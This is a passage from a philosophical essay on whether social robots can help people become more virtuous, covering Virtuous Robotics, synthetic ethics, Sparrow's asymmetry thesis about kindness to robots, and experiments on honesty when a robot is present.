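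*Can Robots Make us Better Humans?* bases its case partly on the robot's assistive role. Because the robot only has to help, nobody needs to establish that it is a moral agent, which avoids a long dispute about consciousness and free will. But an assistive role doesn't guarantee that the help is good, since a robot that taught a boy to hide his feelings would also be assisting him. The approach also needs people to respond to the robot as something like a social partner. In effect, it replaces a philosophical claim about machines with a psychological claim about their users, which is an improvement because researchers can test it.

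The paper also argues that the approach is technically feasible because it moves the cognitive burden from the robot to the user. When a robot asks the woman why she doesn't want her midday tablet, she does the hard work of thinking about the answer. The argument is weaker now that language models let robots do more of the complicated reasoning themselves. The approach can also leave the thinking to people who may not be able to do it, such as someone whose memory is failing.

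The remaining argument is that Virtuous Robotics would be good for users because it would support their self-improvement and fulfilment. The editorial presents this as a hope and a hypothesis. Sandoval told UNSW that social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human interaction, and better than phone apps. The article's only support for the comparison with apps is that he had tried exercise and meditation apps himself. The special issue includes an experiment on children's recycling, but recycling is very different from generosity or courage.

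The editorial is also less opposed to conventional machine ethics than Cappuccio's contrast between imitation and moral learning suggests. It calls the careful use of consequentialist and deontological theories "indispensable" in many circumstances, such as the design of autonomous vehicles. This seems obviously right, since a car should brake without first asking its driver what a considerate person would do. A kitchen robot will also sometimes need to act immediately, such as when its owner is about to take a double dose of medication. So a designer will need rules for some of the robot's actions even if its main purpose is to support moral learning.

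A designer can also use virtue ethics without trying to develop the user's character. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) applies the theory to the machine, giving an elder-care robot a moral character that people can adjust to the standards of a particular setting. This is closer to the imitation approach, but with a model of character instead of a list of duties.

### Synthetic ethics

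Cappuccio and colleagues say their approach is close in spirit to that of the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, who had already proposed using social robots to help people know themselves and grow morally. Damiano and Dumouchel call this proposal synthetic ethics and set it out in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018).

The word "synthetic" refers to a scientific method in which researchers try to understand a process by building something that reproduces it. Biologists build synthetic cells to test theories about how the first living cells formed. Damiano and Dumouchel want to study ethics in a similar way. Researchers would place people and robots together in experiments, see what conduct emerges, and use the results to redesign the robots. People would also learn about themselves, as when a family discovers that the father gives orders to the household robot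 in the same tone he uses with his daughter.

Damiano and Dumouchel developed the approach partly in reply to Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and older people relate to robots. Turkle thinks social robots cheat people by offering an illusion of love and care, and that they should have no place in human relationships. Damiano and Dumouchel object that treating a thing as if it had a mind need not involve a false belief. In their example, a friend lends you an electric jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental". He is telling you to handle it gently and leaving you to work out how, without believing that the saw has moods.

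Damiano and Dumouchel make a similar argument about emotion in *Emotions in Relation* (2020). They hold that people's emotional expressions help them coordinate by influencing what each is ready to do next. They argue that a robot can take part in this process without having any feelings, and that the resulting relationship is limited but authentic. They add that nobody should confuse it with a relationship between people.

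This is a good answer to the claim that every social robot deceives its user, but it is less convincing in the case of the woman who thinks her robot is fond of her. The jigsaw remark works because both friends know that the tool has no moods, and Damiano and Dumouchel themselves accept that treating things as agents often leads people to form beliefs about those things' minds, some of them false. Their practical objection to Turkle's position is still convincing. A blanket condemnation does not distinguish a robot that helps autistic children from one that invites its users to be violent, and engineers who intend to build robots anyway will ignore it.

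Damiano and Dumouchel, in synthetic ethics, and Cappuccio and colleagues, in Virtuous Robotics, both judge a robot partly by how it affects its users, and both see dangers as reasons for better design. Cappuccio and colleagues start with recognised virtues and ask how a robot could help people acquire them. Damiano and Dumouchel assume less at the start. They think that relationships with robots are new enough to need new rules, which people will have to discover case by case. They compare this process of discovery with Aristotle's practical wisdom because it requires close attention to what is new in a situation. They also ask how robots could become "social connectors" that strengthen relationships between people, whereas Cappuccio and colleagues concentrate on the individual user.

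Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald also differ from Damiano and Dumouchel on why abusing a robot is wrong. Damiano and Dumouchel discuss sex robots with a built-in "rape option" and conclude that using it is still rape, because the robot has a place as an agent in a mixed human-robot society. Cappuccio and colleagues think the act is wrong because of what it expresses and reinforces in the person. They would therefore judge differently someone who used such a robot in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies. Their explanation is easier to accept because it doesn't require counting a machine without feelings as a victim.

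Virtuous Robotics gives designers a clear target, and synthetic ethics offers a way to find out whether that target is wrong. The two could work together, but the experimental work is still at an early stage. Rajaonah and Zio (2022), in *Social Robotics and Synthetic Ethics*, propose to study older people with social robots through observation, focus groups and questionnaires, to see whether both the people and the robots could gain ethical expertise. The study has no results yet.

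### The refused tablet again

How would Virtuous Robotics change the robot that brings the midday tablet? The following design is only an illustration.

When the robot arrives, the woman tells it that she would like to manage her own medicines for as long as she can and to stop arguing with her daughter about them. She has now chosen for herself what the robot will support, which is roughly a sense of responsibility for her own health. At noon it waits fifteen minutes to give her a chance to remember her tablet. If she doesn't, it asks whether she had meant to do anything at midday, and it mentions the tablet only if that fails. As she gets better at remembering, it waits longer.

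If she refuses, the robot asks why. If she thinks she has already taken the tablet, it shows her the full compartment. If the tablet makes her dizzy, it suggests that she tell her doctor and offers to make the call. If she can't be bothered, it reminds her of what she said she wanted, leaves the tablet within reach and drops the subject. On Sundays it goes over the week with her. It might point out, for example, that she took five midday tablets and refused two, both times after a bad night, and let her decide what to make of that.

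This robot succeeds if the patient needs fewer reminders and has better reasons for what she does, whereas the Andersons' robot succeeds if it reminds and reports at the right times. By this standard, a week in which she talks to her doctor and then skips two doses could be better than one in which she takes all seven just to stop the reminders. A clinic that paid for the robot might disagree, because it can count the doses she takes much more easily than it can assess her reasons.

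There is some evidence about how older people would view this proposal. The European project ACCOMPANY, which was developing a home-care robot, presented four scenarios to focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports the views of the 55 older participants. All the groups tended to favour reminders, including those to take medication, but they were much less sure about robots that try to change how someone characteristically behaves.

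In one scenario, Nina, who is 70 and has recovered from a stroke, is rude to her daughter and carers, so her robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude. The Dutch groups were fairly open to this. Groups elsewhere were more resistant, and one British participant thought it would be infantilising for a machine to ask for the "magic word" before bringing a cup of tea. Draper and colleagues suggest that reminders are acceptable because they help people carry out their own plans. If so, people are most likely to resent the most ambitious part of Virtuous Robotics, the improvement of character. But someone who, unlike Nina, had asked for help with their manners might be glad of the same robot.

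The redesign doesn't settle what the robot should do if the woman refuses her tablet day after day and missing it is becoming dangerous. The aim of making her a better decision-maker doesn't determine whether the robot should tell somebody, or whom and when. Reporting her on the first day would take away her control of the decision the robot was supposed to help her make, but if it never reports her, she may become seriously ill while it keeps asking for her reasons.

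Reporting also affects the coaching. In another of the scenarios, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, likes her robot's reminders to take her antibiotics but resists its attempts to get her moving, and she isn't honest with her nurse about how little she moves. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, ask whether such a robot is an extension of the health service or a companion that can legitimately keep some things from it. The redesigned medicine robot is meant to be both. If the woman using it suspects that her answers go to the doctor, she will probably give the robot respectable reasons instead of her real ones, and the daily conversation will teach her very little.

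The focus groups could not agree on a threshold either. Louis, who is 75, does not let his robot alert his family when he falls. Participants sympathised with his wish to get up by himself, but they were uncomfortable that he could program the robot never to call for help. They generally wanted some kind of safety net but did not clearly agree on when it should come into use. It was also unclear how much say his family should have. After one fall Louis developed a bladder infection and his daughters-in-law had to look after him, so they had a real interest in knowing about his falls. But some participants suspected that relatives who wanted to stop his online poker were thinking of their inheritance.

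Jenkins and Draper conclude that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. That would support an alert if the missed tablets were likely to cause a stroke, but much less so if they were a mild painkiller. The designer would then be estimating harm and time, much as the Andersons do. A sensible compromise would be for the woman and her doctor to agree on a danger level in advance. The robot would only coach her unless the danger exceeded that level, in which case it would warn her that it was about to contact the doctor and give her the chance to do so first. She would keep some practice in handling the problem herself. But she might reject the agreement on the day it mattered, and the manufacturer would still have to choose a default for customers who never set a level.

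### Whose virtues, and by what means

Anyone who designs a robot to improve people needs some idea of what counts as an improvement. The UNSW article gives generosity, courage, honour, compassion and integrity as examples of "universal virtues", although honour has also led people to fight duels. *Sympathy for Dolores* is more careful, saying that the moral community plays a key role in deciding which traits are virtues and then assuming that compassion, empathy and respect are fundamental today. Few people would dispute that list, but disagreements begin when a designer turns a virtue into behaviour. The Dutch and British participants, for example, could all have valued respect and still disagreed about whether Nina should say please to a machine.

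The best answer is to let users choose what they want to work on. This fits the view in *Sympathy for Dolores* that virtue requires strong personal motivation, and its preference for good examples over paternalistic policies. But a man might ask his robot to make him more ruthless at work, and the designers would have to decide whether it should help. Children mostly can't choose, so adults choose for them. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), focus groups suggested that social robots should promote virtue, and the paper gives the example of a robot that encourages patience, perseverance and kindness in children. Most parents would be happy with those virtues, but they might be less happy if a manufacturer had chosen them.

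Manipulation is a more serious worry, and the recognition argument adds to it. If robots influence people mostly below the level of deliberate thought, they might produce good behaviour without giving anyone a reason for it. Suppose the woman takes her tablet because the robot's face looks sad when she refuses. She has then learned nothing about managing her health. Parents look disappointed too, and children often acquire good habits before they understand the reasons, but an adult who has asked for help with a decision can reasonably expect something better. One useful test is whether the robot would still influence her if she knew exactly how and why it was doing so. The Sunday review would pass easily, but a sad face that the manufacturer had tuned to increase the number of tablets taken probably would not.

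In the ACCOMPANY scenarios, Frank is 89 and isolated, and his daughter wants him to try an online fishing forum. A French participant suggested showing it to him by pretending to press the wrong button, because sometimes one has to use "fair means and foul". Frank might well enjoy the forum. But if he found out that his robot used such tricks, even with good intentions, he would have good reason to distrust its next recommendation.

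The woman may also come to depend on the robot. If she remembers her tablet only because the robot is standing in the doorway, she has not formed much of a habit. The designer could check by switching the reminders off for a week, although a company that charges a monthly fee has little incentive to show customers that they no longer need its product. Some dependence is harmless, such as relying on a pill box, and someone with a failing memory may always need reminders. Dependence matters more if the woman starts to rely on the robot's judgement in place of her own, and asks it whether she ought to be annoyed with her daughter.

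The robot's popularity could also be used to pressure its users. Some ACCOMPANY participants thought that a person who accepts a robot for a therapeutic purpose has agreed to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues say that nobody should force a reluctant person to comply, but that it could be reasonable to take the robot away. They note that someone who valued its other features might then put up with the parts they disliked to keep it. Taking the robot away may be fair when it is expensive medical equipment, but it makes much less sense when the robot is a moral coach, since the people who lost it would often be the ones with the most to learn.

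### Character and shared practices

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubts that people have the character traits that virtue ethics describes. He points to psychological experiments in which people's circumstances affect how they act more than their supposed traits do. If he is right, the character traits a robot is meant to develop in its users may not exist.

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald accept that character can be fragmented and inconsistent, but they think Harman concludes too much. Aristotle distinguished a virtuous person from a continent one, who does the right thing while wanting to do something else, and a vicious person from an incontinent one, who knows better but gives in. An experiment that records only behaviour cannot distinguish the two people in either pair. Two men might walk past somebody who needs help, one without a thought and the other after an inner struggle, and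 both would get the same score.

This is a reasonable defence, but it creates a difficulty for Virtuous Robotics. If outward behaviour can't show that people lack virtues, it can't easily show that a robot has given them any. If people in a trial behaved better with a robot in the room, it would still be unclear whether they had changed. To find out, researchers would at least have to follow them for a long time, in different situations, after the robot had gone.

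*Sympathy for Dolores* requires only dispositions that are relatively stable and consistent within a limited area, which suggests modest goals. A robot might help the woman to be honest with her doctor about missed doses, but it probably won't make her more honest in general. Even if Harman were completely right, the robot could still be useful as part of her circumstances, as a smoke alarm is, and the designer would then have no reason to phase it out.

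Coeckelbergh makes a different criticism in his own contribution to the special issue. As Cappuccio and colleagues summarise it, he thinks Western ethics has given too much importance to individual agency and rational deliberation, when character depends on relationships and on a culture's practices. A practice is a shared activity, such as nursing, with its own history and standards. People learn those standards from others, through their bodies as well as their minds. A nurse learns patience partly by learning how to stand at a bedside and how fast to move. A child who kicks a robot may also have learned this from others, at home or at school, and correcting only the child would not address the source of the behaviour.

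None of this removes personal responsibility, but it could change how we explain the woman's refusal to take her tablet. Perhaps her doctor keeps changing her prescription without explaining why, and her daughter counts the tablets in front of her. Refusing one may be the only say she has left in her own care. A robot that coached her to be more responsible would then be trying to correct her character when the problem is how others look after her.

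Cappuccio and colleagues could accept most of this, since they already hold that communities help to determine what counts as a virtue, but it would change what they need to build. The robot might suggest that the woman ask her doctor to explain the new prescription and, with her permission, tell the daughter that counting the tablets makes things worse. Damiano and Dumouchel's idea of a robot as a social connector fits this version better than the idea of a mirror does. This version would also bring the daughter back into the decision, so that she could keep learning when to press her mother and when to leave her alone.

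## Whether kindness to a robot can be a virtue

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, which Google then owned, released a video of a 160-pound, four-legged robot named Spot. A man kicks Spot hard in the side twice to show that the robot can lurch and recover its balance. Many viewers still felt sorry for it. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quotes one who knew that Spot wasn't sentient but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. The animal rights group PETA said it would not lose sleep over the incident, though it thought most reasonable people would find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

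Sparrow would criticise a person who enjoyed beating a robot dog, but he can find nothing to admire in someone who pats hers every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and always speaks to it kindly. On his view, people can show real vice but not real virtue in how they treat robots. This asymmetry thesis seems to be a problem for Virtuous Robotics, which is based on the hope that people can build good character partly through their dealings with machines.

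### The "cruel habits" argument

People who try to explain what is wrong with kicking a robot dog usually start with the effects on the person who kicks it. The argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral status because they were not rational. He still condemned cruelty to animals, because he thought people who are insensitive to an animal's suffering are more likely to treat other people badly. If the same is true of robots, someone who kicks a robot dog is forming a habit that will eventually harm real dogs or people.

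Sparrow avoids this argument because it depends on a disputed empirical claim, that enjoying representations of violence makes people more violent, and so will convince only those who already believe that claim. People have argued over it for decades in debates about violent video games and pornography. Some find it obvious, while others see little or no evidence for it and point to the lack of any visible effect on national crime rates.

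He does not call the claim false. Advertising works by associating products with fantasies of pleasure, so it would be odd if representations had no influence on behaviour. He also warns roboticists that they have a stake in the claim, because a robot can teach people something useful only if what they learn from it affects what they do later. This applies to a robot that coaches people in generosity as much as to one that teaches arithmetic.

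Two simpler explanations are also inadequate. Kicking somebody else's robot damages their property, but so does kicking their bicycle, and property damage can't explain why people dislike watching a man abuse a robot he owns. Kicking a robot may also upset bystanders, but Sparrow (2023) points out in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* that anything one does will upset some people, including things that are clearly right.

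Sparrow's own explanation appeals to character. Suppose a man owns two robot butlers, one black and one white. He is polite to the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Most people would call this racist even if they didn't know how he treats other people. The beating expresses an attitude he already has, and that attitude is bad whether or not it leads to anything else. Similarly, Sparrow thinks that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.

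So it matters a lot why somebody kicks a robot. CNNMoney's reporter described the Boston Dynamics employees as smiling gleefully. They showed cruelty if they smiled because the robot looked like a dog in trouble, but not if they smiled because their machine had stayed upright.

*Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, by Miyahara and Shimizu, calls the argument about habits the "moral cultivation argument" and the argument about attitudes the "moral character argument". Ordinary people seem to reason in both ways. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robot abuse for *Whether We Care, How We Reason*. Participants who scored low on progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while those who scored high thought more about the future.

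### Why a pat might not count

Sparrow offers two explanations for why kind feelings towards a robot are not enough for virtue, even if cruel feelings are enough for vice.

He starts from the general point that apparent virtue deserves more suspicion than apparent vice. Apparent virtue is more likely to be fake, because there are more ways to go wrong than to go right. Missing a vice is also worse than missing a virtue, since a cruel person can go on hurting people unnoticed, while generosity continues even if nobody notices it. People therefore look more closely at whether a supposedly good act could have worked. A bungled murder attempt is still nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly bungled attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person really wanted to help. A robot can be neither hurt nor helped, and this counts against kindness to it much more than it excuses cruelty.

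This explains only why kindness to a robot should count for less. To show that it isn't virtuous at all, he turns to practical wisdom, which Aristotle held that every virtue requires. Practical wisdom includes knowing enough about how the world works to pursue good ends. Kindness aims at the welfare of people or animals. A robot has no welfare, and a practically wise person knows this. So someone who pats a robot for the robot's sake lacks the wisdom that kindness requires, however warm her feelings are. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, so a man can be badly confused about the world and still be cruel.

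Some responses to robots can still be good under this argument. A woman who winces when she sees someone kick Spot may be reacting out of concern for real dogs, in which case her wince is evidence of a kind disposition. But Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones. A wince is immediate, whereas someone who chooses to pat a robot dog every day has had time to remember that it is a robot.

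He makes an exception for reasonable mistakes. Suppose a driver sees what looks like an injured dog at the roadside, stops in the rain to rescue it, and finds that it is a robot. She showed no lack of practical wisdom, so her act might well be virtuous, although some philosophers would judge practical wisdom by the facts and not by what the person could have known. In 2020 he thought that engineers were a long way from building robots that anyone could reasonably mistake for an animal or a person for more than a moment. Such mistakes are much easier to make with machines that have no bodies. The exception seems to cover a customer who is patient with a tired-sounding support agent and has no way to tell that it is a chatbot.

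In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from months of conversation that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and he wanted Google to take its well-being into account. Miyahara and Shimizu regard this as compassion that has gone too far, much as a pleasant person goes too far if he never confronts a friend about a bigoted remark. A wise person would notice how strongly the system seems like somebody and then consider the whole exchange. Lemoine had asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, a question that assumed it was. A language model can produce answers that fit a false premise. When Janelle Shane asked another model, GPT-3, what it was like being a squirrel, it replied that being a squirrel was very exciting.

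Sparrow calls acting out good behaviour with robots morally neutral at best. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) goes further and argues that people who show a chatbot the respect they owe to equals debase themselves. That seems too strong for someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit, but more plausible for someone who feels obliged to consider its feelings before switching it off. The worry matters for the design of a moral coach, because a robot that won cooperation by pleading would train its users to overlook a difference between robots and people that they need to notice.

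### What practice can still do

Sparrow denies that practising on a robot is itself kindness, but he explicitly does not deny that someone could become kind by doing it. Although he writes near the end of his paper that "our dreams of virtue cannot make us virtuous", he goes on to say that the argument may change if dealings with robots do shape how people treat living creatures. There might then be a case for robots that encourage "kindness", although the same robots would presumably do more damage when people were cruel to them.

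The asymmetry thesis therefore limits the moral-learning approach without refuting it. If Sparrow is right, a child who learns to be gentle with the humanoid robot Kaspar has not been kind to it, but she may still have learned something that helps her to be kind to her brother. Aristotle's learners also practise just acts before they are just. But the thesis does rule out counting her gentleness towards Kaspar as the success. A designer who reports only that children have become nicer to the robot has not shown that they have become kinder to people.

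The thesis also covers less of Virtuous Robotics than it seems to. It applies most clearly to virtues such as kindness, which need someone who can benefit. When the woman with the midday tablet learns to manage her own medicines, she benefits herself, so it doesn't matter that the robot gains nothing. If the robot encourages her to be honest with her doctor, she is being honest with a real person. Even keeping her temper with the robot is a mixed case, because her anger is real. In his 2023 article, Sparrow suggests that thinking about what our behaviour reveals may give us a reason to control our tempers with machines. Someone who succeeds in this for the right reasons seems to exercise at least a little self-control, and it is not obvious why that shouldn't count as virtue.

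The evidence so far is mixed on whether practice on machines carries over to people. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two preregistered studies with 1,261 people in total. In the first, participants worked on a creative task with either an AI or what they believed was a person. Those who had worked with the AI then rated another person's work more negatively. The second study found the same effect even when participants thought that the person would never see the rating. By contrast, Sentience Institute's *Moral spillover in human-AI interaction* mentions research in which a hug from a robot led people to give more to charities that help humans.

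These results weaken the claim that how people treat machines never affects how they treat each other. They do not show that kindness to machines makes people kinder, because the researchers did not compare people who had practised kindness with people who had practised cruelty. A friendly robot may even make people less kind. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes research by Kim and McGill, who found that people who had seen robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more willing to support inhumane working practices, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. Their explanation is that when a machine seems human, people start to think of humans as more like machines. Another of their studies found the reverse, so the effect depends on the circumstances. A designer therefore can't assume that a robot which brings out warm feelings will improve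 how its owner treats people.

### Coeckelbergh's replies

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) gives the fullest response to the asymmetry thesis. He first questions inferring how people should judge from how they do judge. People may be quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, but they may be wrong about this, and learners might do better with more praise. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on intuitions alone. But Sparrow also gave a reason for judging this way, that overlooking a vice does more harm than overlooking a virtue, and recommending more praise does not answer it.

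Coeckelbergh argues that vice also requires knowledge. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to understand what he is doing and how to do it. If he doesn't, he is clumsy or ignorant rather than vicious. So if false beliefs about robots prevent virtue, they should prevent vice too.

Sparrow can accept most of this. A cruel person needs to know something about the world, but he may not need a correct belief about whether his victim can suffer. The harder case is someone who knows that the robot feels nothing and beats it anyway. He can't be trying to hurt it. He enjoys the look of suffering, so the vice must lie in his attitude to what the robot represents. But then a kind attitude to what a robot represents ought to count as a virtue too. A widower might stroke a robot built to look like the dog he and his wife once had. He knows it is a machine, and he is no more deluded than someone who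 puts flowers on a grave. Sparrow could say that this is love or loyalty and not kindness, since nobody is better off for it. That would save his claim about kindness, but he would have to give up the wider claim that people cannot show real virtues in how they treat robots.

Coeckelbergh raises a related complaint about consistency. The appeal to character was supposed to let us judge how people treat robots without asking about consequences or about what robots are. Yet kindness to a robot fails Sparrow's test because of what the robot is and because the robot gains nothing from it. Coeckelbergh thinks this loses much of the advantage of appealing to character. He also anticipates the reply that kindness has to respond to a need the person has correctly perceived, whatever the outcome. That reply seems good enough. Sending food to a hungry friend is kind even if the parcel gets lost, but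 sending food to a statue is not, because a statue has no need for it.

An illusion about a robot can be partial, as when a person wrongly believes that a remote-controlled robot is intelligent but knows that it is a machine. If a single false belief were enough to rule out virtue, hardly anyone could be kind to animals, because most people believe something false about them. Coeckelbergh concludes that Sparrow has to say which false beliefs matter. A natural answer is the ones that make the act seem kind. A man who thinks his cat understands English can still be kind to it, because the cat does enjoy his company. But if he thinks his robot enjoys his company, he is wrong about what would make the act kind.

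Coeckelbergh also raises the political question of who gets to decide what a robot really is. This matters because companies sell robots as "companions" and "friends", and men with power have long denied that other people had needs like their own. These concerns are a good reason to stay open to evidence that some future machine has interests, but a weaker reason to think that Spot might have them.

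His most useful reply for the moral-learning approach concerns people who have no illusions about the robot. A person who knows that a robot is a simulation, and doesn't think it benefits from kindness, could still treat it kindly as practice for being kind to people later, much as pilots learn real skills in simulators. She has a realistic goal and some idea of how to reach it, which looks like practical wisdom and not a lack of it.

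Coeckelbergh himself has doubts about this reply. It assumes a sharp line between practising a virtue and exercising it, and it assumes that imitation which is not real kindness at the time can lead to real kindness later. He finds both assumptions problematic. If she repeatedly does what a kind person does, he doesn't see why this should fail to lead to virtue. If what she does is very different, it is poor training. He prefers to say that she is really training kindness, just as the pilot is really training to fly.

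The comparison with pilots supports Sparrow's view almost as much, though. A pilot who lands perfectly in a simulator has used a real skill but has not carried any passengers safely. Simulators also work because they reproduce the difficult parts of flying. A robot dog that never falls ill, snaps at visitors or needs a walk in the rain reproduces mostly the pleasant part of caring for a dog. Kindness is difficult largely because other creatures' needs conflict with our own, so a robot that trained people in kindness would have to place inconvenient demands on them.

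### The first experiment

Sparrow based his claim of an asymmetry on his own intuitions and on audience reactions at conferences and seminars, and said he regretted not running a formal experiment. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran the first one, reported in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They preregistered it and analysed responses from 146 native English-speaking adults in the United States.

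The team wrote 40 short stories about people and robots, one for each combination of ten levels of moral permissibility and four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance). In one story at the lowest level, Paul yells at a robot that suggested a better way of arranging his work, knocks it over and kicks it into the rain. In one at the highest, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken-off arm. Each participant read the four stories at a single level. They rated the character of the person in each story on 24 statements, six per virtue, and then rated how permissible the behaviour was, how right or wrong it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved.

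If Sparrow is right, perceived virtue should rise steeply as behaviour goes from cruel to neutral and then level off as it becomes kind. Wang and colleagues fitted seven types of curve to the ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in virtue scores three of these curves explained, adjusted for the number of terms in each.

| Curve | Courage | Temperance | Prudence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
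| Straight line | 0.489 | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.447 |
| Quadratic | 0.492 | 0.447 | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| Cubic | 0.545 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |

The cubic curve fitted best for all four virtues. Wang and colleagues classify it as symmetrical. They conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty, and that the data do not support the asymmetry.

The type of curve alone cannot establish this. Every cubic, *ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d*, is symmetrical about the point where its bend changes direction, at *x* = −*b*/3*a*. But praise and blame balance only if that point falls at morally neutral behaviour, and it could fall anywhere. The quadratic row better supports the team's conclusion. A quadratic can bend in a single direction, as Sparrow's prediction requires, but allowing for that bend improved the fit over a straight line by no more than 0.005.

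A more serious problem is that the graph's horizontal axis shows how participants morally rated the behaviour, not how cruel or kind it was. One of the three questions asked directly about blame and praise. If people condemn a kick more strongly than they praise a pat, that difference would affect their ratings of both the behaviour and the person, so a graph of one against the other could look symmetrical.

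The behaviour ratings were also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate, was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With three questions, that implies an average correlation of only about 0.12 between them. The wording may be partly responsible, since participants had to answer questions such as how right or wrong the behaviour was on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yet the combined rating correlated with the virtue scores at 0.65 to 0.70, and a scale with such low reliability should normally correlate with them at no more than about 0.53. The ratings therefore probably contain more information than the alpha suggests, but something went wrong with either the questions or the calculation. Until the problem is identified, the exact shape of the curves deserves little weight.

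The stories raise doubts too. In several of them, people are harmed or helped as well as robots, so participants may have been judging negligence and honesty towards people. For example, Emma ignores safety warnings and a robot injures a worker, and Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a robot cashier malfunctions. Wang and colleagues themselves note that risking one's life for an object may be reckless rather than brave. None of the 40 stories describes someone simply petting a robot, which is the case Sparrow started from. Participants also read about the events rather than watching them. Their scores for the four virtues were almost interchangeable, which suggests that they formed one overall impression of each person as good or bad.

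A cleaner test would show people someone kicking or patting either a real dog or a robot dog, with everything else the same. If Sparrow's thesis is right, replacing the real dog with a robot would reduce praise for the pat much more than blame for the kick. But the test would measure only what observers think of the person with the robot. They could be wrong about whether she is showing a virtue, and their ratings wouldn't show whether she has become kinder. To find that out, researchers would have to watch how she treats people afterwards.

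## Experiments on honesty, recycling and the treatment of robots

Proponents of Virtuous Robotics mostly cite experiments that recorded what people did while a robot was in the room or said soon afterwards. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the robot's purpose.

In a hypothetical school class, pupils mark their own spelling tests and report their scores, and some add a mark or two. The school brings in a robot to encourage honest marking, and the reported scores become more accurate. The pupils may be complying only because they think the robot could catch them, in which case the cheating will return when the robot leaves. Their attitude may have changed, so that they now say cheating is worse than they used to think, though this may not stop them from cheating when they do badly. Or they may have formed a habit and will go on marking honestly in that classroom next term without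 much thought.

Even a habit can be narrow. A girl who always marks her tests honestly might still lie to her mother about a broken vase. If she had the virtue of honesty, she would tell the truth because she cared about not misleading people, even in situations she had never practised and when it was to her disadvantage.

Compliance may turn into a habit if it lasts long enough, and a habit may be the start of a virtue. But pupils who behave well only in front of the robot may learn that the rule applies only when something is watching. Researchers therefore have to test for a habit or a virtue separately from compliance.

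### Cheating with a robot in the room

Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues, in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015), paid 60 adults in Pittsburgh to look at a square for 1.25 seconds and report which half contained more dots. In the first 42 rounds, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one 1 cent. In the next 84, reporting one half earned 10 cents and reporting the other earned 1 cent, whether or not the answer was right, although the instructions still asked for accuracy. Participants could earn more in these rounds by misreporting.

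Twenty people worked alone, 20 with an experimenter in the room, and 20 with a robot head with two eyes displayed on a screen. The robot glanced around and regularly turned towards the participant, and the experimenter followed prompts to do the same. Neither could see the participant's screen.

To separate cheating from honest mistakes, Hoffman and colleagues subtracted the proportion of rounds with errors towards the worse-paid side from the proportion with errors towards the better-paid side. Honest mistakes should roughly cancel out. The difference was 0.286 for people working alone, 0.201 with the experimenter and 0.199 with the robot. They concluded that the robot reduced cheating as much as the human did.

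The evidence for this is weak. The difference reached significance only when the team pooled the robot and human groups after the fact and used a one-tailed test (p = 0.05), which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give p ≈ 0.10. A two-tailed comparison of the robot group alone with the people who worked by themselves would give p ≈ 0.15, if scores varied by a similar amount in each group. The team found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups (p = 0.71).

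Participants also reported less guilt after working with the robot than with the experimenter (1.50 compared with 2.42 on a seven-point scale). If this effect is real, it is a problem for moral learning, because guilt is one of the things that lead people to correct themselves. But this result is also uncertain, since the overall difference in guilt between the three groups was not significant.

Hoffman and colleagues suggested that organisations might use robots to supervise people, which would rely on compliance. They also expected that if robots were there only to discourage cheating, people would find out and start ignoring them. The researchers did not test the participants' honesty again.

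Forlizzi, Saensukopa and colleagues (2016) studied the question outside the laboratory by leaving a tray of sweet snacks with a "Reserved" sign in a student common area. In some sessions nobody appeared to be watching the tray, in others an experimenter sat beside it reading, and in others a tall robot with an expressive face stood next to it. The table shows how many of the people who passed within two metres took a snack.

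| Observer | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 50 | 3 of 44 | 3 of 214 | 9 of 308 |
| Human | 1 of 89 | 0 of 38 | 1 of 83 | 2 of 210 |
| Robot | 0 of 83 | 2 of 88 | 13 of 132 | 15 of 303 |

About 5% of passers-by took a snack in front of the robot, compared with 3% when nobody was watching and 1% in front of a person. But 13 of the 15 snacks went in a single session, and some people took one after seeing somebody else do it, so we can't conclude that the robot made people less honest. The robot also drew attention to the food. With the robot there, 72% of passers-by looked at the display, compared with 34% when there was no observer. Among those who looked, about the same proportion took a snack, 7% with the robot and 8% with no observer.

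Still, the robot did not deter people as the human observer did. One student got a friend to turn it round so that he could take a cookie, and another remarked that it was only a robot and wasn't listening. Forlizzi and colleagues explain this by saying that people may obey a rule because they fear getting caught or because they care what others think of them. The robot made people suspect that it was monitoring them, but they did not seem to care about its opinion. Similarly, in two larger experiments, 848 people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person, whether or not the machine had human features.

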